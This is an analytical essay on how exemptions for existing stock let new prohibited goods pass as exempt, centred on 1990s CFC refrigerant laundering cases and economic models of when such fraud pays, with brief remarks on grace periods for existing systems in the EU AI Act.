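# How exemptions for old stock and existing systems let new prohibited goods pass as exempt, and what this means for AI rules

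## What an exemption for existing things covers, and how new things can enter it

When a government bans a product, it usually exempts what already exists. The American ban on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), refrigerant gases that damage the ozone layer, is a simple example. Under the rules in the US Environmental Protection Agency's guide *Importing Ozone-Depleting Substances*, an importer may petition to bring in used CFCs but may import new ones only for a few uses, such as laboratory analysis. Yet newly made CFC-12 and CFC-12 recovered from old refrigerators and cleaned can be nearly identical and come in cylinders that look the same. Anyone who can pass off new gas as used can therefore import it despite the ban.

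A grandfather clause exempts things that existed before a set date, called the cut-off date, from a new rule. The exemption lasts permanently or until a sunset date, when it ends. The term comes from laws that Southern US states passed around 1900, which exempted men from new voting tests if their ancestors could vote before the Civil War. The tests therefore shut out Black citizens but not poor white ones. The goods, machines or AI models that an exemption lawfully covers are its exempt stock. Laundering through an exemption means passing off new prohibited production as part of that stock.

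AI law now has clauses like this too. The EU's AI Act gives a grace period to certain systems already on the market, so regulators will eventually have to decide whether a given system is the same one that was already on the market.

### Five ways to define "old"

The definition of "old" determines how hard that decision is, because it determines what a cheat has to fake and what an inspector has to check. The definitions below overlap, and a single law may combine several.

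An item-based exemption covers only the units that existed at the cut-off date, not identical ones made later. EU product law normally works unit by unit. According to the European Commission's *What does it mean 'placing a product on the Union market'?*, each individual product must meet the requirements in force on the day it first enters the EU market. UK government guidance also applies the concept of placing on the market to each individual product, not to a product type, even when the manufacturer makes a whole series.

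A seller makes a false claim under this definition by presenting a newly made unit as one that existed before the cut-off date. To check the claim, an inspector needs something that ties the unit to an old record, such as a serial number, and some assurance that nobody has put the same number on a second unit. This works badly for bulk goods such as gas, because a serial number identifies the cylinder but not its contents, which anyone with a pump can change. However, the exempt stock can only shrink, so a good count at the cut-off date gives inspectors a maximum. If sellers later sell more units than existed at that date, some of those units are new.

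An exemption for a type or design covers every unit of a design already on sale, including units made later. The EU uses this kind of exemption for high-risk AI systems, meaning those in listed sensitive uses, such as hiring, or in certain regulated products. Under a regulation amending the AI Act, if one unit was lawfully on the market before the cutoff date, later units of the same type and model are also exempt as long as the design stays unchanged.

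When the exemption covers a design that was already on sale, making more units is legal, and there is no limit to check a count against. Someone can cheat by selling a redesigned product under the old name. The inspector has to establish when the first unit went on sale and whether the design has changed since. The inspector can't reliably tell whether it has changed unless somebody recorded the old design at the time, in enough detail to allow a comparison.

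**The date of manufacture or of first sale.** Every exemption for existing things needs an event that separates old from new, such as manufacture or first sale. The choice matters for goods that are unsold in a warehouse on the cut-off date, which are old by date of manufacture but new by date of first sale. American CFC law uses the date of production or import. EPA's *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (1998), a rule that tightened the controls on imports, confirms that CFCs lawfully produced or imported before the phase-out can still be used after it, unless another regulation restricts them. For most of these chemicals the phase-out date was 1 January 1996.

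Even "first sale" can have more than one meaning. The EU banned certain single-use plastic products from 3 July 2021. In discussions about clearing old stock, the European Commission pointed out that the plastics directive counts the first supply on the market of a member state, whereas general EU product guidance counts the first supply on the EU market as a whole. On the Commission's reading of the directive, a carton of plastic cutlery could count as old stock in one member state but as new stock in another.

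False claims to this kind of exemption rely on a false date, such as a backdated invoice or a production stamp from the wrong year. An inspector can check a date of manufacture against factory records and sometimes against the object itself, since some materials show measurable signs of age. A first sale leaves no mark on the goods, so the inspector can check its date only against contracts, invoices and delivery records.

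**Previous use.** The exemption for recycled CFCs covers gas that has been used before, so the importer has to show that the gas was once used in a machine. Previous use is an imperfect stand-in for age. Developing countries could go on making CFCs until 2010, so gas made there in 1998, put into a refrigerator and later recovered would count as used even though it was made after the American cut-off date.

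Chemical tests are of limited use in telling new CFCs from used ones, partly because the law requires used gas to be purified before sale. US regulations forbid the sale of used CFCs as a refrigerant unless they have been reclaimed. EPA's *Analysis of Equipment and Practices in the Reclamation Industry* (2015) describes reclamation as filtering, drying, distilling and chemically treating the gas until it meets an industry purity specification. The version of that specification in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Appendix A to Subpart F of Part 82* applies to refrigerants "regardless of source", so a laboratory test for compliance will give the same result for virgin (newly made) gas and well-reclaimed gas. Contamination is also weak evidence that gas is used, because a little of it makes new gas look used, and EPA's 1998 rule mentions the adulteration of new production.

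That leaves provenance, the documented or measurable history of where and when a thing was made. EPA asks petitioners what type of equipment the gas came from, who removed it, when, how much there was and what replaced it. The last question is useful because a real cooling plant that gave up its CFCs must have switched to another chemical, bought new equipment or stopped needing cooling. The 1998 rule added the whole chain of custody, with contact details for each "source facility" (the exact location where the gas was drained from a machine), each company that collected the gas and each previous owner. A false claim relies on an invented history, so the inspector has to check that the plant, the machine and the job existed. This is laborious, and in 1998 EPA conceded that it was deciding on petitioners' documents without inspecting each site.

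**Purpose.** Some exemptions allow new production, but only to service old equipment. The standard example is HCFC-22, a refrigerant that damages the ozone layer less than CFCs do. Weaver reports in *Imported Refrigerant Could Be Hot Goods* that new American air conditioners have not used it since 2010, but owners of older ones still need large quantities for refills. From 2015, the Clean Air Act permits virgin (previously unused) HCFCs as refrigerants only in appliances manufactured before 1 January 2020.

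Diverting gas imported for an exempt use closely resembles laundering, except that the importer openly declares the gas as new and misstates only where it will go. The statement may even be true at import, because the importer can change plans later. An inspector at the border can check the licence and the stated use, but has to follow the goods to the workshop to learn whether the statement was true. A customs training manual hosted by UN CC:Learn, a United Nations learning platform, describes the same weakness for methyl bromide, a fumigant that remains exempt for treating quarantined cargo. Sellers may divert it to other users, and the manual suggests inspecting markets to find it.

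### Laundering compared with stockpiling, life extension and smuggling

Three other practices also keep restricted goods in circulation after a ban, and accounts of "loopholes" tend to run them together with laundering.

Stockpiling is buying or making more of a thing before the cut-off date. A dealer who fills a warehouse with CFC-12 in 1995 and sells it in 1997 is stockpiling, and is usually within the law. The stock may be much larger than the lawmakers had in mind, but the dealer can truthfully say it was made before the cut-off.

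Life extension is repairing or upgrading an exempt thing so that it keeps its exemption while becoming largely new. For example, a power company might replace an exempt plant's boiler one year and its turbine a few years later, calling each job maintenance. Whether this is lawful depends on where the rule draws the line between a repair and a new product. The Blue Guide, the EU's official guide to its product rules, uses a three-point test. The first point is whether the product's original performance, purpose or type has changed, according to *The new blue EU updates key Blue Guide to products laws* (2022), by the law firm Cooley. Cooley also notes that spare parts which count as finished products must meet the rules in force when they go on the market, so a machine's exemption does not automatically cover its parts.

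Ordinary smuggling does not use the exemption. In one case, US customs agents seized ninety cylinders of CFC-12 that someone had hidden in a private boat and taken to Florida. Shipping CFC-12 labelled as HFC-134a, a refrigerant that does not harm the ozone layer, is also ordinary smuggling, and a portable gas analyser can expose it. A launderer declares the right chemical but lies about its past, for instance with false papers tracing new CFC-12 to a dismantled cold store. Customs services make the same distinction. *Protect the Ozone Layer*, a checklist on the website of the Dutch tax authority (Belastingdienst), lists mislabelling as used or recycled gas separately from mislabelling as another chemical and from concealment.

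Actual offenders can combine smuggling and laundering. Process Engineering's *CFC smuggling ring broken by EU* (2000) describes a ring that imported more than 1,000 tonnes of Chinese CFCs. The company at its centre labelled 80 containers as a different coolant and also told customs authorities in three countries that its goods were recycled. Counting the full tonnage as either laundering or smuggling would therefore be wrong.

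The distinction matters because a remedy for one practice may do nothing about another. Stricter paperwork does not stop a stockpiler, whose papers are in order, but an earlier cut-off date or a limit on quantity might. Life extension calls for a test of how much change makes a thing new, or a date when the exemption ends. X-ray scanners and gas analysers catch smugglers but not launderers, because a laundered shipment contains what the manifest lists. A government can counter laundering by demanding better proof of origin or by narrowing the exemption. Down To Earth's *It comes and it goes* reports that the Netherlands banned all CFC imports in 1995 because new CFCs were hard to tell from recycled ones. Such a ban leaves launderers no exemption to claim, but it also ends honest recyclers' trade and does not stop smugglers.

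### What evidence exists, and why successful laundering goes uncounted

Seizures and convictions give the strongest evidence because an investigator has reconstructed what happened, but they overrepresent offenders who were careless or were reported.

Administrative records cover more cases, but a refusal does not establish fraud. EPA received 182 petitions to import used CFCs and similar chemicals in 1997, and the files show who claimed what. The agency objected to some petitions, and then to resubmitted versions, only because information was missing, and approved them once they were complete.

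Comparing quantities can reveal laundering that can't be detected from any single document. The UN CC:Learn manual advises customs officers to check whether a country that claims to export recycled gas has the plants to recycle it. It adds that genuinely used gas is rare in world trade, since new gas is often cheaper and countries tend to reuse recovered gas at home. A large shipment of "used" refrigerant is therefore a little suspicious even before anyone checks its documents. This method can show that more gas is declared as used than is plausible, but it cannot identify which cylinders contain new gas.

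Two sources give figures for all illegal trade in CFCs, including smuggling by boat and under false chemical names, so neither figure can serve as an estimate of laundering. *A Brief History of Illegal Trade in ODSs and HFCs*, from EFCTC, an industry body for refrigerant makers, cites up to 38,000 tons a year in the mid-1990s, equal to 20% of legal trade. The UN CC:Learn manual gives the illegal share as up to 15% of world CFC trade in roughly the same period. The two percentages may not use the same base.

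There is even less evidence for AI. Under the European Union amendment, the main duties for high-risk systems begin on 2 December 2027 at the earliest, so nobody has yet had much reason to pass off a new system as an exempt one. The available evidence consists of the wording of the laws, experiments on whether one model can be told from another, and experience with chips, where export controls have been in force for longer.

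Direct counts of successful laundering are scarce because official statistics record the laundered goods as lawful. Buyers have no reason to complain, since the gas still cools. Until the 1998 rule, a petition to import used CFCs succeeded automatically if EPA had not replied within 15 working days, and the agency acknowledged that petitions it would otherwise have refused had gone through this way. Those shipments were recorded as used gas, whatever was in the cylinders. International reports also miss successful laundering. *Illegal trade*, compiled by the Ozone Secretariat, the office that serves the ozone treaties, relies on governments to report "fully proved cases". It therefore leaves out launderers whose papers convinced the inspector, and a country with few entries may have honest traders or may not have looked hard for illegal trade.

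## Theory: why lawmakers exempt existing things, and when the exemption invites fraud

Successful laundering leaves few records, so it helps to work out where it would be worthwhile before looking for cases. That depends partly on why lawmakers grant exemptions, because the reason for an exemption affects how large it is and how long it lasts.

### The case for sparing what exists

The main economic argument for exemptions concerns money that owners have already spent. Shavell (2008), in *On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering*, gives the example of a factory that installed a smoke scrubber five years ago, as the rules then required. A better and cheaper scrubber has since come out. A new factory should install the new scrubber. The old factory would pay full price for it but gain only the improvement in pollution control over its existing scrubber.

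Shavell gives a numerical example. Suppose an old safety device leaves a 7% chance of an accident that would cause $700,000 of harm, an expected harm of $49,000. A new device costs $20,000 and cuts the chance to 5%, which lowers the expected harm by $14,000. The new device costs more than the harm it prevents, so the old one should stay. But if the harm turns out to be $900,000, and a $22,000 device would cut the chance to 4%, switching prevents $27,000 of expected harm and the exemption should end.

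Other costs can tip the balance. Call the old and new accident risks r₀ and r₁, the harm h and the price of the new device x. Let m be the upkeep of the old device, s its resale value and t the cost of refitting. The old device should stay if

r₀h + m ≤ x + r₁h + t − s

The exemption would no longer be worthwhile in the first example if upkeep on the old device cost $9,000, but it would be worthwhile again in the second if refitting cost $8,000.

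The argument applies only to investments that last. Lawmakers don't exempt experienced drivers from a new speed limit, because slowing down wastes no earlier investment. The argument also needs adapting for a stock of banned goods, because an old scrubber continues to prevent harm, while stored CFCs do harm when they leak. The better argument for exempting CFCs is that they keep old refrigerators running, so owners don't have to scrap or convert them. Shavell's reasoning allows for this, since even a factory with no scrubber may deserve an exemption if adding one to a finished building costs much more than including it in the design of a new one.

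Lawmakers also appeal to reliance, the idea that people planned around the old law. Hsu (2006) describes the reasons given for exempting existing facilities when the US Congress tightened air pollution rules in 1977: a sudden change would frustrate owners' expectations and discourage investment, and pollution equipment was cheaper to install during construction. The US Supreme Court made the fairness argument in *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994), writing that "settled expectations should not be lightly disrupted."

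Constitutions sometimes limit what legislatures can do to existing owners. The American Takings Clause, for example, requires the government to pay for private property it takes. Serkin and Vandenbergh (2018), in *Prospective Grandfathering*, point out that even unsuccessful claims under the clause can put political pressure on a government, because owners' grievances may look legitimate. A ban on selling goods already in a warehouse can make them worthless, even though it is not retroactive in the strict sense because it does not punish anyone for past conduct.

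Lawmakers also exempt existing things to win political support. Stavins (2005), in *The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation*, explains that the owners and workers of existing plants know what they stand to lose, while the future owners of unbuilt plants do not yet know that they will be affected. In the 1960s, California car owners successfully fought rules that would have made them retrofit their cars. Future buyers of new cars were much harder to organise. Existing firms may also welcome strict rules for newcomers, since these keep competitors out. Richard Revesz, a law professor at New York University, described the exemption of existing polluters as partly "a way to buy the support of existing sources," as Harvey (2016) reports in *Legal Experts Debate "Grandfathering" in Clean Air Act*.

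If the votes argument is right, lawmakers may have to choose between a ban with an exemption and no ban at all. Some laundering would then be acceptable, as long as the ban still stopped most new production.

### The case against

Kaplow (1986), in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions*, argues that uncertainty about future law is much like other business risks, which governments normally leave to the market. Kaplow (2003) restates the argument in *Transition Policy* by comparing a change in the law to a flood. If the government compensates people for flood damage, they will build too much on flood plains. Similarly, a firm that suspects its product may be harmful should invest less in it, but has less reason to do so if it might be exempt from a future ban. Where the product was harmful all along, Kaplow's reasoning supports retroactive liability, because a firm that expected to be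 held liable would take the full harm into account from the start.

Kaplow also calls the reliance argument circular. Whether people expect exemptions depends on whether governments usually grant them, so their expectations cannot be used to decide which policy is right.

This argument depends on assumptions, which Kaplow sets out openly:

- The new rule is a good one.
- People know the government's policy on exemptions in advance, and the government sticks to it.
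- That policy does not affect which reforms pass.
- Private insurance or widely spread share ownership can handle the risk of legal change, at least as well as the government can.

The need for votes contradicts the third assumption. Kaplow replies that concessions can overcome opposition to bad reforms as well as good ones. Also, an industry that expects protection when it loses a privilege has more reason to lobby for the privilege in the first place.

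The assumption about insurance looks weaker. In *Risk Aversion and the Desirability of Attenuated Legal Change*, Shavell (2014) argues that insurance against legal change is largely unavailable, mainly because a new law causes losses to many policyholders at once, and that it is then generally better to soften the change. Masur and Nash (2010) also conclude that private markets cannot adequately insure against legal change. The lack of insurance is less serious for a large company, whose many shareholders each bear a small part of the loss, than for a repairer who has put savings into a stock of refrigerant.

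Shavell and Kaplow disagree more directly about the type of law involved. Shavell accepts the case against exemptions where firms pay for all the harm they cause, through liability or a pollution tax. Such a firm will replace its old scrubber exactly when that is worthwhile, without a special rule. But most regulation sets a standard that firms must meet. Shavell argues that a regulator can then limit the exemption to firms for which switching would be wasteful. The exemption also does not distort the firms' earlier choice of scrubber, because the regulator made that choice.

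Shavell concedes that an exemption can still attract more firms into a harmful activity. This matters a great deal for banned goods because, unless the old law capped production, each firm chose how much to make before the cut-off date. Kaplow's objection therefore applies to the size of the exempt stock, even if Shavell is right about scrubbers.

The two camps disagree less about very long exemptions. Stavins studies "vintage-differentiated" rules, which are stricter for newer units. In Stavins's model, a firm runs a machine until its rising upkeep cost equals the revenue it brings in. A rule that makes new machines more expensive gives the firm a reason to keep the old one longer. If newer machines would have been cleaner even without the rule, total pollution can rise temporarily, and tightening the standard for new machines can make this worse. The increase can continue for a very long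 time with power plants and buildings, which last for decades.

Nash and Revesz (2007), in *Grandfathering and Environmental Regulation*, add that owners have more incentive to keep old plants if they may modernise them without meeting the new standards. They conclude that fairness cannot justify exemptions without significant limits. Shavell defends exemptions in principle, but he also criticises the unlimited exemption for old American power plants. Upkeep gets more expensive as a plant ages and pollution controls improve, so the original reason for the exemption weakens.

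An obvious remedy is to withdraw the exemption when an owner changes the exempt thing too much. Zoning rules often do this once the cost of alterations exceeds 50% of a building's value. Shavell shows that some owners will then spend up to the limit and stop. One factory might give up a useful staff cafeteria to stay under the limit. Another might extend the life of its power plant with a modest upgrade but not install a cleaner furnace, even though it would have been cheap to do so during the work.

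Revesz and Westfahl Kong (2011), in *Regulatory Change and Optimal Transition Relief*, argue that lawmakers should design the new standard and the exemption together. A very strict standard for newcomers achieves little if the exemption leaves few newcomers to meet it. A milder standard with a less generous exemption may do more.

Kaplow also points out that a government that compensates owners in money can ban the product completely, whereas an exemption lets production or use continue. Under a complete ban, launderers would have no exemption to claim, as with the Dutch import ban. They could still seek compensation for goods made after the cut-off date, but they would have to deceive the government once, when claiming payment, and could not go on selling to the public for years.

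### When laundering pays

Shavell's model assumes that firms comply with the law and that the state can tell which of them are exempt, although Shavell notes that finding this out costs money. Laundering breaks both assumptions. A simple model shows when a seller would try it. Laundering one unit is profitable if

p − c − k − qF > 0

Here p is the price of exempt goods, and c is the cost of making a new unit and getting it to market. The cost of disguising a unit, such as by forging papers or relabelling, is k. The chance of being caught is q, and F is the penalty per unit, including the value of any seized goods. The model assumes that sellers care only about average profit, though a seller who fears prison would want a larger margin.

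An invented market for a refrigerant illustrates the incentive. Before the ban, a cylinder costs $60 to make, including a normal profit, and sells for $60. Owners of old machines buy 11,000 cylinders a year. For every 1,000 fewer cylinders on sale each year, the price rises by $40. After the ban, a launderer still pays $60 for a new cylinder and spends $20 disguising it as exempt. The chance of being caught is 5% and the penalty is $2,000 per cylinder, so the expected penalty is $100 per cylinder. Laundering is profitable when the price is above $180 (60 + 20 + 100).

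Suppose inspectors introduce a test that separates old gas from new fairly well. Launderers then have to spend $80 on a better disguise, and the chance of being caught rises to 15%. The break-even price becomes $60 + $80 + $300 = $440. The table shows the profit on the first laundered cylinder as the exempt supply runs down.

| Exempt cylinders sold per year | Price | Profit without the test | Profit with the test |
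|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 8,000 | $180 | $0 | −$260 |
| 5,000 | $300 | $120 | −$140 |
| 2,000 | $420 | $240 | −$20 |
| 1,000 | $460 | $280 | $20 |

The price rises because fewer lawful cylinders are left for the owners of old machines. Kaplow notes that scarcity can likewise turn existing manufacturers' expected loss into a gain if a ban applies only to new manufacturers. The gain also attracts fraud. In the invented market, a test that deters all laundering in the early years fails once the exempt supply falls to 1,000 cylinders.

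The price of exempt cylinders cannot rise above the cost of converting or replacing a machine, which is $500 here. Demand also falls as old machines wear out. If half the machines were gone, and owners bought half as many cylinders at any given price, 2,000 exempt cylinders would sell for $340 each instead of $420. An exemption is therefore most exposed to fraud when the exempt stock runs out faster than the machines that depend on it.

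Laundering also lowers the price. With 5,000 exempt cylinders and no test, launderers would keep adding gas until the price fell from $300 to $180. At that price owners buy 8,000 cylinders, 3,000 of them new. A regulator who saw a low, steady price might therefore mistake illegal production for an ample exempt stock.

Higher penalties are a weak substitute for detection when few offenders get caught. At a price of $300 and without the test, the penalty would have to exceed $4,400 per cylinder to deter laundering at a 5% chance of being caught, and $22,000 at a 1% chance. A small company might go bankrupt before paying fines that large on every cylinder in a shipment. A good test works better because it raises both k and q, but the model leaves out the test's cost to honest sellers. If proving that a cylinder is old costs more than the cylinder is worth, honest recyclers will leave the market,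 and the exempt supply will shrink faster.

Even if the result is positive, an offender may smuggle the goods instead of laundering them. Smuggling saves the cost of inventing a history but risks discovery at the border. If smuggling is more profitable, criminals may not use the exemption until better scanners make smuggling harder.

With a type-based exemption, lawful new production keeps p from rising. The gain from fraud is instead the compliance cost that the seller of a disguised redesign avoids. This gain is larger when the new rules are stricter and when the seller can make more units.

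### Checking claims against the stock

An accounting check turns the earlier idea of comparing quantities into a formula:

claimed exempt sales ≤ opening stock + plausible recovery − what has been used

The opening stock is everything that existed at the cut-off date. Recovery is what recyclers could have collected from old machines since then. The amount used includes earlier sales to users, exports and losses.

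Suppose, again with invented numbers, that dealers held 20,000 cylinders at the cut-off date and that recyclers can recover at most 2,000 a year, or 8,000 over four years. By the end of the third year, the market has used 22,000. During the fourth year, sellers can have no more than 20,000 + 8,000 − 22,000 = 6,000 exempt cylinders to sell. If they report selling 7,000 to users as exempt, at least 1,000 of those cylinders are not exempt.

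The check depends on accurate estimates. If the opening count could be wrong by 10%, or 2,000 cylinders, an excess of 1,000 could be a counting error. The regulator has to leave out sales between dealers, or it will count the same cylinder twice. The amount of gas recovered is especially uncertain, because it depends on how many old machines remain, how much gas each holds and how much leaks out before a technician arrives. If the regulator accepts recyclers' figures without checking them, launderers can raise the limit by reporting gas that nobody recovered.

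Passing the check doesn't show that sales are honest, either. If 3,000 genuine cylinders sit forgotten in a warehouse, launderers can sell 3,000 new ones without exceeding the limit. The check works best late in an exemption's life, when little stock should remain, provided that errors have not piled up over the years. Scarcity may also make laundering most profitable then.

### When people know the cut-off date in advance

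Advance notice lets firms adapt, but it also gives them time to build up exempt stock. Shavell describes a firm that starts a harmful activity earlier than it otherwise would to qualify for the exemption. Kaplow notes that delaying a new rule can have a similar effect, because investors hurry to qualify for the old treatment. *Grandfathering* (2019), a review of environmental uses of these exemptions, finds that they remove the incentive to cut pollution before regulation arrives, though they are sometimes the only possible mechanism.

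In the invented refrigerant market, a dealer could buy a cylinder for $60 before the cut-off date, spend $50 on storage and interest, and sell it three years later for $300. The $190 profit is larger than the launderer's $120 and involves no crime, so anyone who sees the ban coming and has the money should prefer stockpiling to laundering.

Stockpiling can even displace laundering. If dealers stored enough to raise the exempt supply from 5,000 to 8,000 cylinders a year, the price would fall to $180 and laundering would no longer be profitable, even without the test. The stockpilers would still make $70 a cylinder. But the ban would prevent much less harm, since the extra 3,000 cylinders a year are just as damaging as laundered ones. The larger opening stock also raises the limit in the accounting check for years afterwards, so more laundered cylinders could pass the check once the real stock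 runs low.

Notice also gives dishonest dealers time to prepare their records. A dealer with 1,000 cylinders in its warehouse might declare 5,000, then bring in 4,000 new ones after the cut-off date. The accounting check would miss this because the opening stock already includes the false figure. To catch it, inspectors would have to count the cylinders on the cut-off date or soon after.

A government can prevent the rush to stockpile by setting a cut-off date earlier than the rule's announcement. Nash (2010) examines a related device, "retrospective allocation," for exempt rights to use natural resources, and treats it as a caveat to economists' usual presumption against transition relief. A past date raises the fairness objection again, because people who lawfully made goods between that date and the announcement lose the exemption. They also have a strong motive to backdate their goods,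 which may be only a few weeks newer than the exempt ones.

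## Seizures and prosecutions: new refrigerants sold as recycled

In the 1990s, refrigerants met most of the conditions for profitable laundering. New CFCs cost little in countries that could still make them and sold for many times as much in countries that could not, while used CFCs could cross borders under looser rules. Investigators caught some of the traders who passed off new CFCs as used.

### What the Montreal Protocol banned and what it spared

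CFCs are synthetic compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine that replaced refrigerants more dangerous to people, such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide. *HFC Smuggling* (Welch, 2017) puts world CFC consumption at about 1.1 million tonnes a year by the late 1980s. CFCs are stable enough to drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine. The chlorine destroys the ozone that protects people and plants from that light.

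The 1987 Montreal Protocol set different deadlines for rich and poor countries to phase out CFCs. *Unfinished Business*, a 2001 report by Clark and Newman for the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, gives the timetable. Industrial countries had to cut their consumption by 75% by 1994 and end it by 1996, apart from a few essential uses. Developing countries had to freeze theirs in 1999, halve it by 2005 and end it by 2010. The EU banned production a year early, from 1 January 1995. For about fourteen years, then, factories in China could lawfully make CFCs that factories in Germany or the United States could not.

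The treaty defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports, but excludes used gas. According to *ODS Tracking* (Brack, Saunders and colleagues, 2006), a feasibility study for the treaty's members, this exclusion was meant to encourage recycling. Under the treaty, "recycled" gas has had only basic cleaning, such as filtering and drying, and is less thoroughly treated than "reclaimed" gas.

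Owners of existing machines needed recycled CFCs. Equipment built for CFCs generally could not run on the new refrigerants without conversion, and Down To Earth reports that 130 million American cars still had CFC air conditioning. Recycling let owners refill those air conditioners without new production. But because "used" CFCs did not count toward a country's treaty limit, it could import any amount of them.

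The United States at first counted used CFCs towards its import quotas. It stopped on 1 January 1994 to align its rules with the treaty. From then until EPA introduced its petition system in 1995, importers could bring in a shipment without a quota by calling it used.

American tax law gave traders another reason to call new gas recycled. By 1995 the federal tax on new CFCs was $5.35 a pound and made up more than half the price of a 30-pound cylinder. Gas recovered within the United States was exempt, and smugglers labelled new gas as recycled to avoid the tax, according to Welch. In 2002 a federal appeals court ruled in *F.R.C. International v. United States* that gas recovered from machines in China did not qualify for the exemption, so importers owed the tax even on foreign gas that really was used.

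### How the fraud worked

The Environmental Investigation Agency's *Crime and Crime Again* (2023), a history of the illegal trade, contains enough detail to reconstruct the usual steps:

1. The trader bought new CFCs in a country that still made them. In 1997 Chinese suppliers asked about $2 a kilogram.
2. The supplier or a broker provided papers that described the gas as used. Some offered fake recycling certificates.
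3. If customs officers might test the gas, someone contaminated it slightly.
4. The trader imported it as recycled, with a licence if the country required one.
5. Dealers sold it alongside genuine recycled gas and stock from before the ban.

Much of this evidence comes from an undercover operation in 1997, when the Environmental Investigation Agency set up a front company and asked Chinese traders to supply CFCs to Europe. One trader said that "some clients ask us to reduce purity and make R12 [CFC-12] like recycled" so that they could get an import licence. Down To Earth reports that in 1995 a Spanish campaign group accused two firms of adding water vapour to new Russian CFCs and selling them as reclaimed. The trader's remark is stronger evidence than this accusation because he was describing his own business, but he was trying to win a customer and may have exaggerated.

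According to The Independent, illegal CFCs in Britain quickly merged with legal stockpiled and recycled supplies, after which customs officers could no longer track them.

### The Russian licence

Russia was the main early source of gas for this fraud. It had missed the 1996 deadline, and seven of its factories could still make a combined 52,700 tonnes of CFCs a year.

In 1995 the European Commission licensed a British subsidiary of an American company to import 2,000 tonnes of recycled CFCs from Russia. The Environmental Investigation Agency calls this amount unfeasibly large, because Russia was still making new CFCs and offered no incentive to recover old ones. The Dehon Group, which had about a third of Europe's CFC business, estimated that all of Europe recycled about 1,000 tonnes that year, half the amount licensed.

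The gas went to Britain under Inward Processing Relief, a customs scheme for goods that a company will process or repackage and then re-export. The papers gave its final destination as Latin America or the Caribbean, but the traders diverted it to the United States. They falsely described it as recycled to get it into Europe and as transit cargo to get it into the United States.

British trade statistics suggest that the licence covered only part of the imports. *Customs inquiry into secret trade in CFCs* (Schoon, 1995) reported that 3,800 tonnes of Russian CFCs had entered Britain in the first six months of the year, and that the Commission had permitted only 500 tonnes. That figure does not match the 2,000-tonne licence, which may have come later in the year, or one of the accounts may be wrong. On either figure, at least 1,800 tonnes had no licence, and importing gas without a licence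 is ordinary smuggling even if the importer calls it recycled. The government learned of the excess only because companies that made CFC substitutes noticed it and reported it.

### The Taifun case

Taifun, a small company near Frankfurt, was at the centre of the ring that imported more than 1,000 tonnes of CFCs and similar gases from China. It brought the gas into Rotterdam under the name of a legal chemical and called it "recycled" only when selling it on to other EU countries, according to The Independent's *Banned CFCs' racket broken*. The recycling claim therefore laundered gas that had already entered the EU by ordinary smuggling.

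The papers falsely identified the gas as R-227, a legal replacement. This should have looked odd to anyone who knew the industry, because nobody in China was making R-227 at the time. Taifun told its customers a more plausible lie, that the gas was recycled material from German military stockpiles.

A Belgian customer became suspicious in 1997 when a consignment arrived in cylinders with Chinese markings. Tests found no impurities in the gas, so the company concluded that it could not have been recycled and told the authorities, who then intercepted another 150 tonnes at Rotterdam. The test alone would have been weak evidence, because well-reclaimed gas is also pure. The markings were stronger evidence, because a German army depot was unlikely to hold Chinese cylinders.

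The Environmental Investigation Agency reported that Taifun imported 650 tonnes of CFCs and 365 tonnes of halons (related gases used to put out fires) over three years. In 2001 a court gave Taifun's director a two-year suspended sentence and a fine worth €230,000. This was the first case of trafficking in ozone-depleting substances to reach a court in the EU.

Under the earlier model of when laundering is profitable, a trader in Taifun's position could have made money even if certain of being caught, as long as most of the gas was sold first. CFC-12 that cost $2 a kilogram in China sold for $35 as "recycled" gas in the EU. That price may have been unusually high, since The Independent gave a range of £6 to £18, but even at £6 the 650 tonnes of CFCs would have brought in £3.9 million. The fine was about €0.23 for each kilogram Taifun imported. A prison sentence that the director had to serve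 might have outweighed the profit.

### A brief stay in a machine, and a seizure in St Petersburg

A broker in Singapore described a more elaborate version of the fraud to undercover investigators in 2003. According to the broker, traders smuggled new CFCs into South Africa through neighbouring countries, pumped them into refrigeration equipment in the mining industry, then quickly removed them and sold them to the United States as recycled. The Environmental Investigation Agency reports that American officials responded by refusing further licences for recycled CFCs from South Africa.

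If the broker was telling the truth, this method defeats an exemption that depends only on previous use. The gas had been in a machine, the mine existed, and a technician could have honestly signed a statement that the gas came out of the mine's cooling plant. An inspector would have had to ask when the gas went in. But the story rests on one trader's word, and the American response shows only that officials thought it plausible.

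The record of a later case, in St Petersburg, is less complete. *Tracing suspicious shipments of ozone-depleting Substances*, a slide presentation by the Environmental Investigation Agency, describes how port officials there seized 39 tonnes of "recycled" CFCs from China in 2010. The importer had tried three times to get a licence, giving purposes that included making inhalers and destroying the gas. China confirmed it had issued no licence to export recycled CFCs. A broker in Britain had agreed the sale with a Russian buyer, and both had links to the illegal trade of the 1990s.

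This is good evidence that the shipment was illegal, but it does not establish that the gas was new, because it concerns licences and the people involved rather than the contents of the cylinders. The same doubt applies to the more than 600 tonnes of "recycled" CFCs that went from China to Russia in 2007 and 2008. That is a suspiciously large quantity of used gas, and if it was new, the seizure caught only a small part of the trade.

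### How much illegal gas there was

Like the figures given earlier, the estimates below cover illegal trade of every kind.

| Place and period | Estimate in tonnes | Who made it |
|---|---:|---|
| United States, CFC-12 only, 1994–95 | 7,500–15,000 | US authorities |
| Europe, 1995 | 8,000 | Dehon Group |
| Europe, 1996 | 6,500 | Dehon Group |
| Europe, around 1997 | 10,000–20,000 a year | Industry analysts |
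| World, mid-1990s | 20,000 a year | Clark and Newman |
| World, late 1990s | 40,000 a year | *Tracing suspicious shipments of ozone-depleting Substances* |
| World, mid-2000s | 7,000–14,000 a year | Brack and colleagues |

One of the two world figures for the 1990s is twice the other, although both come from publications of the Environmental Investigation Agency. Estimates for Europe also varied widely in 1997, when the group published its first findings. The Los Angeles Times' *Many Nations Circumventing Ban on CFCs, Environmental Group Says* gave the group's own estimate as 6,000 to 10,000 tons a year, while The Irish Times' *Chemicals traded illegally* cited "official estimates" of up to 20,000 tonnes. Another claim was that Russian factories alone supplied smugglers with 30,000 tonnes a year, which is more than the lower of the two world figures.

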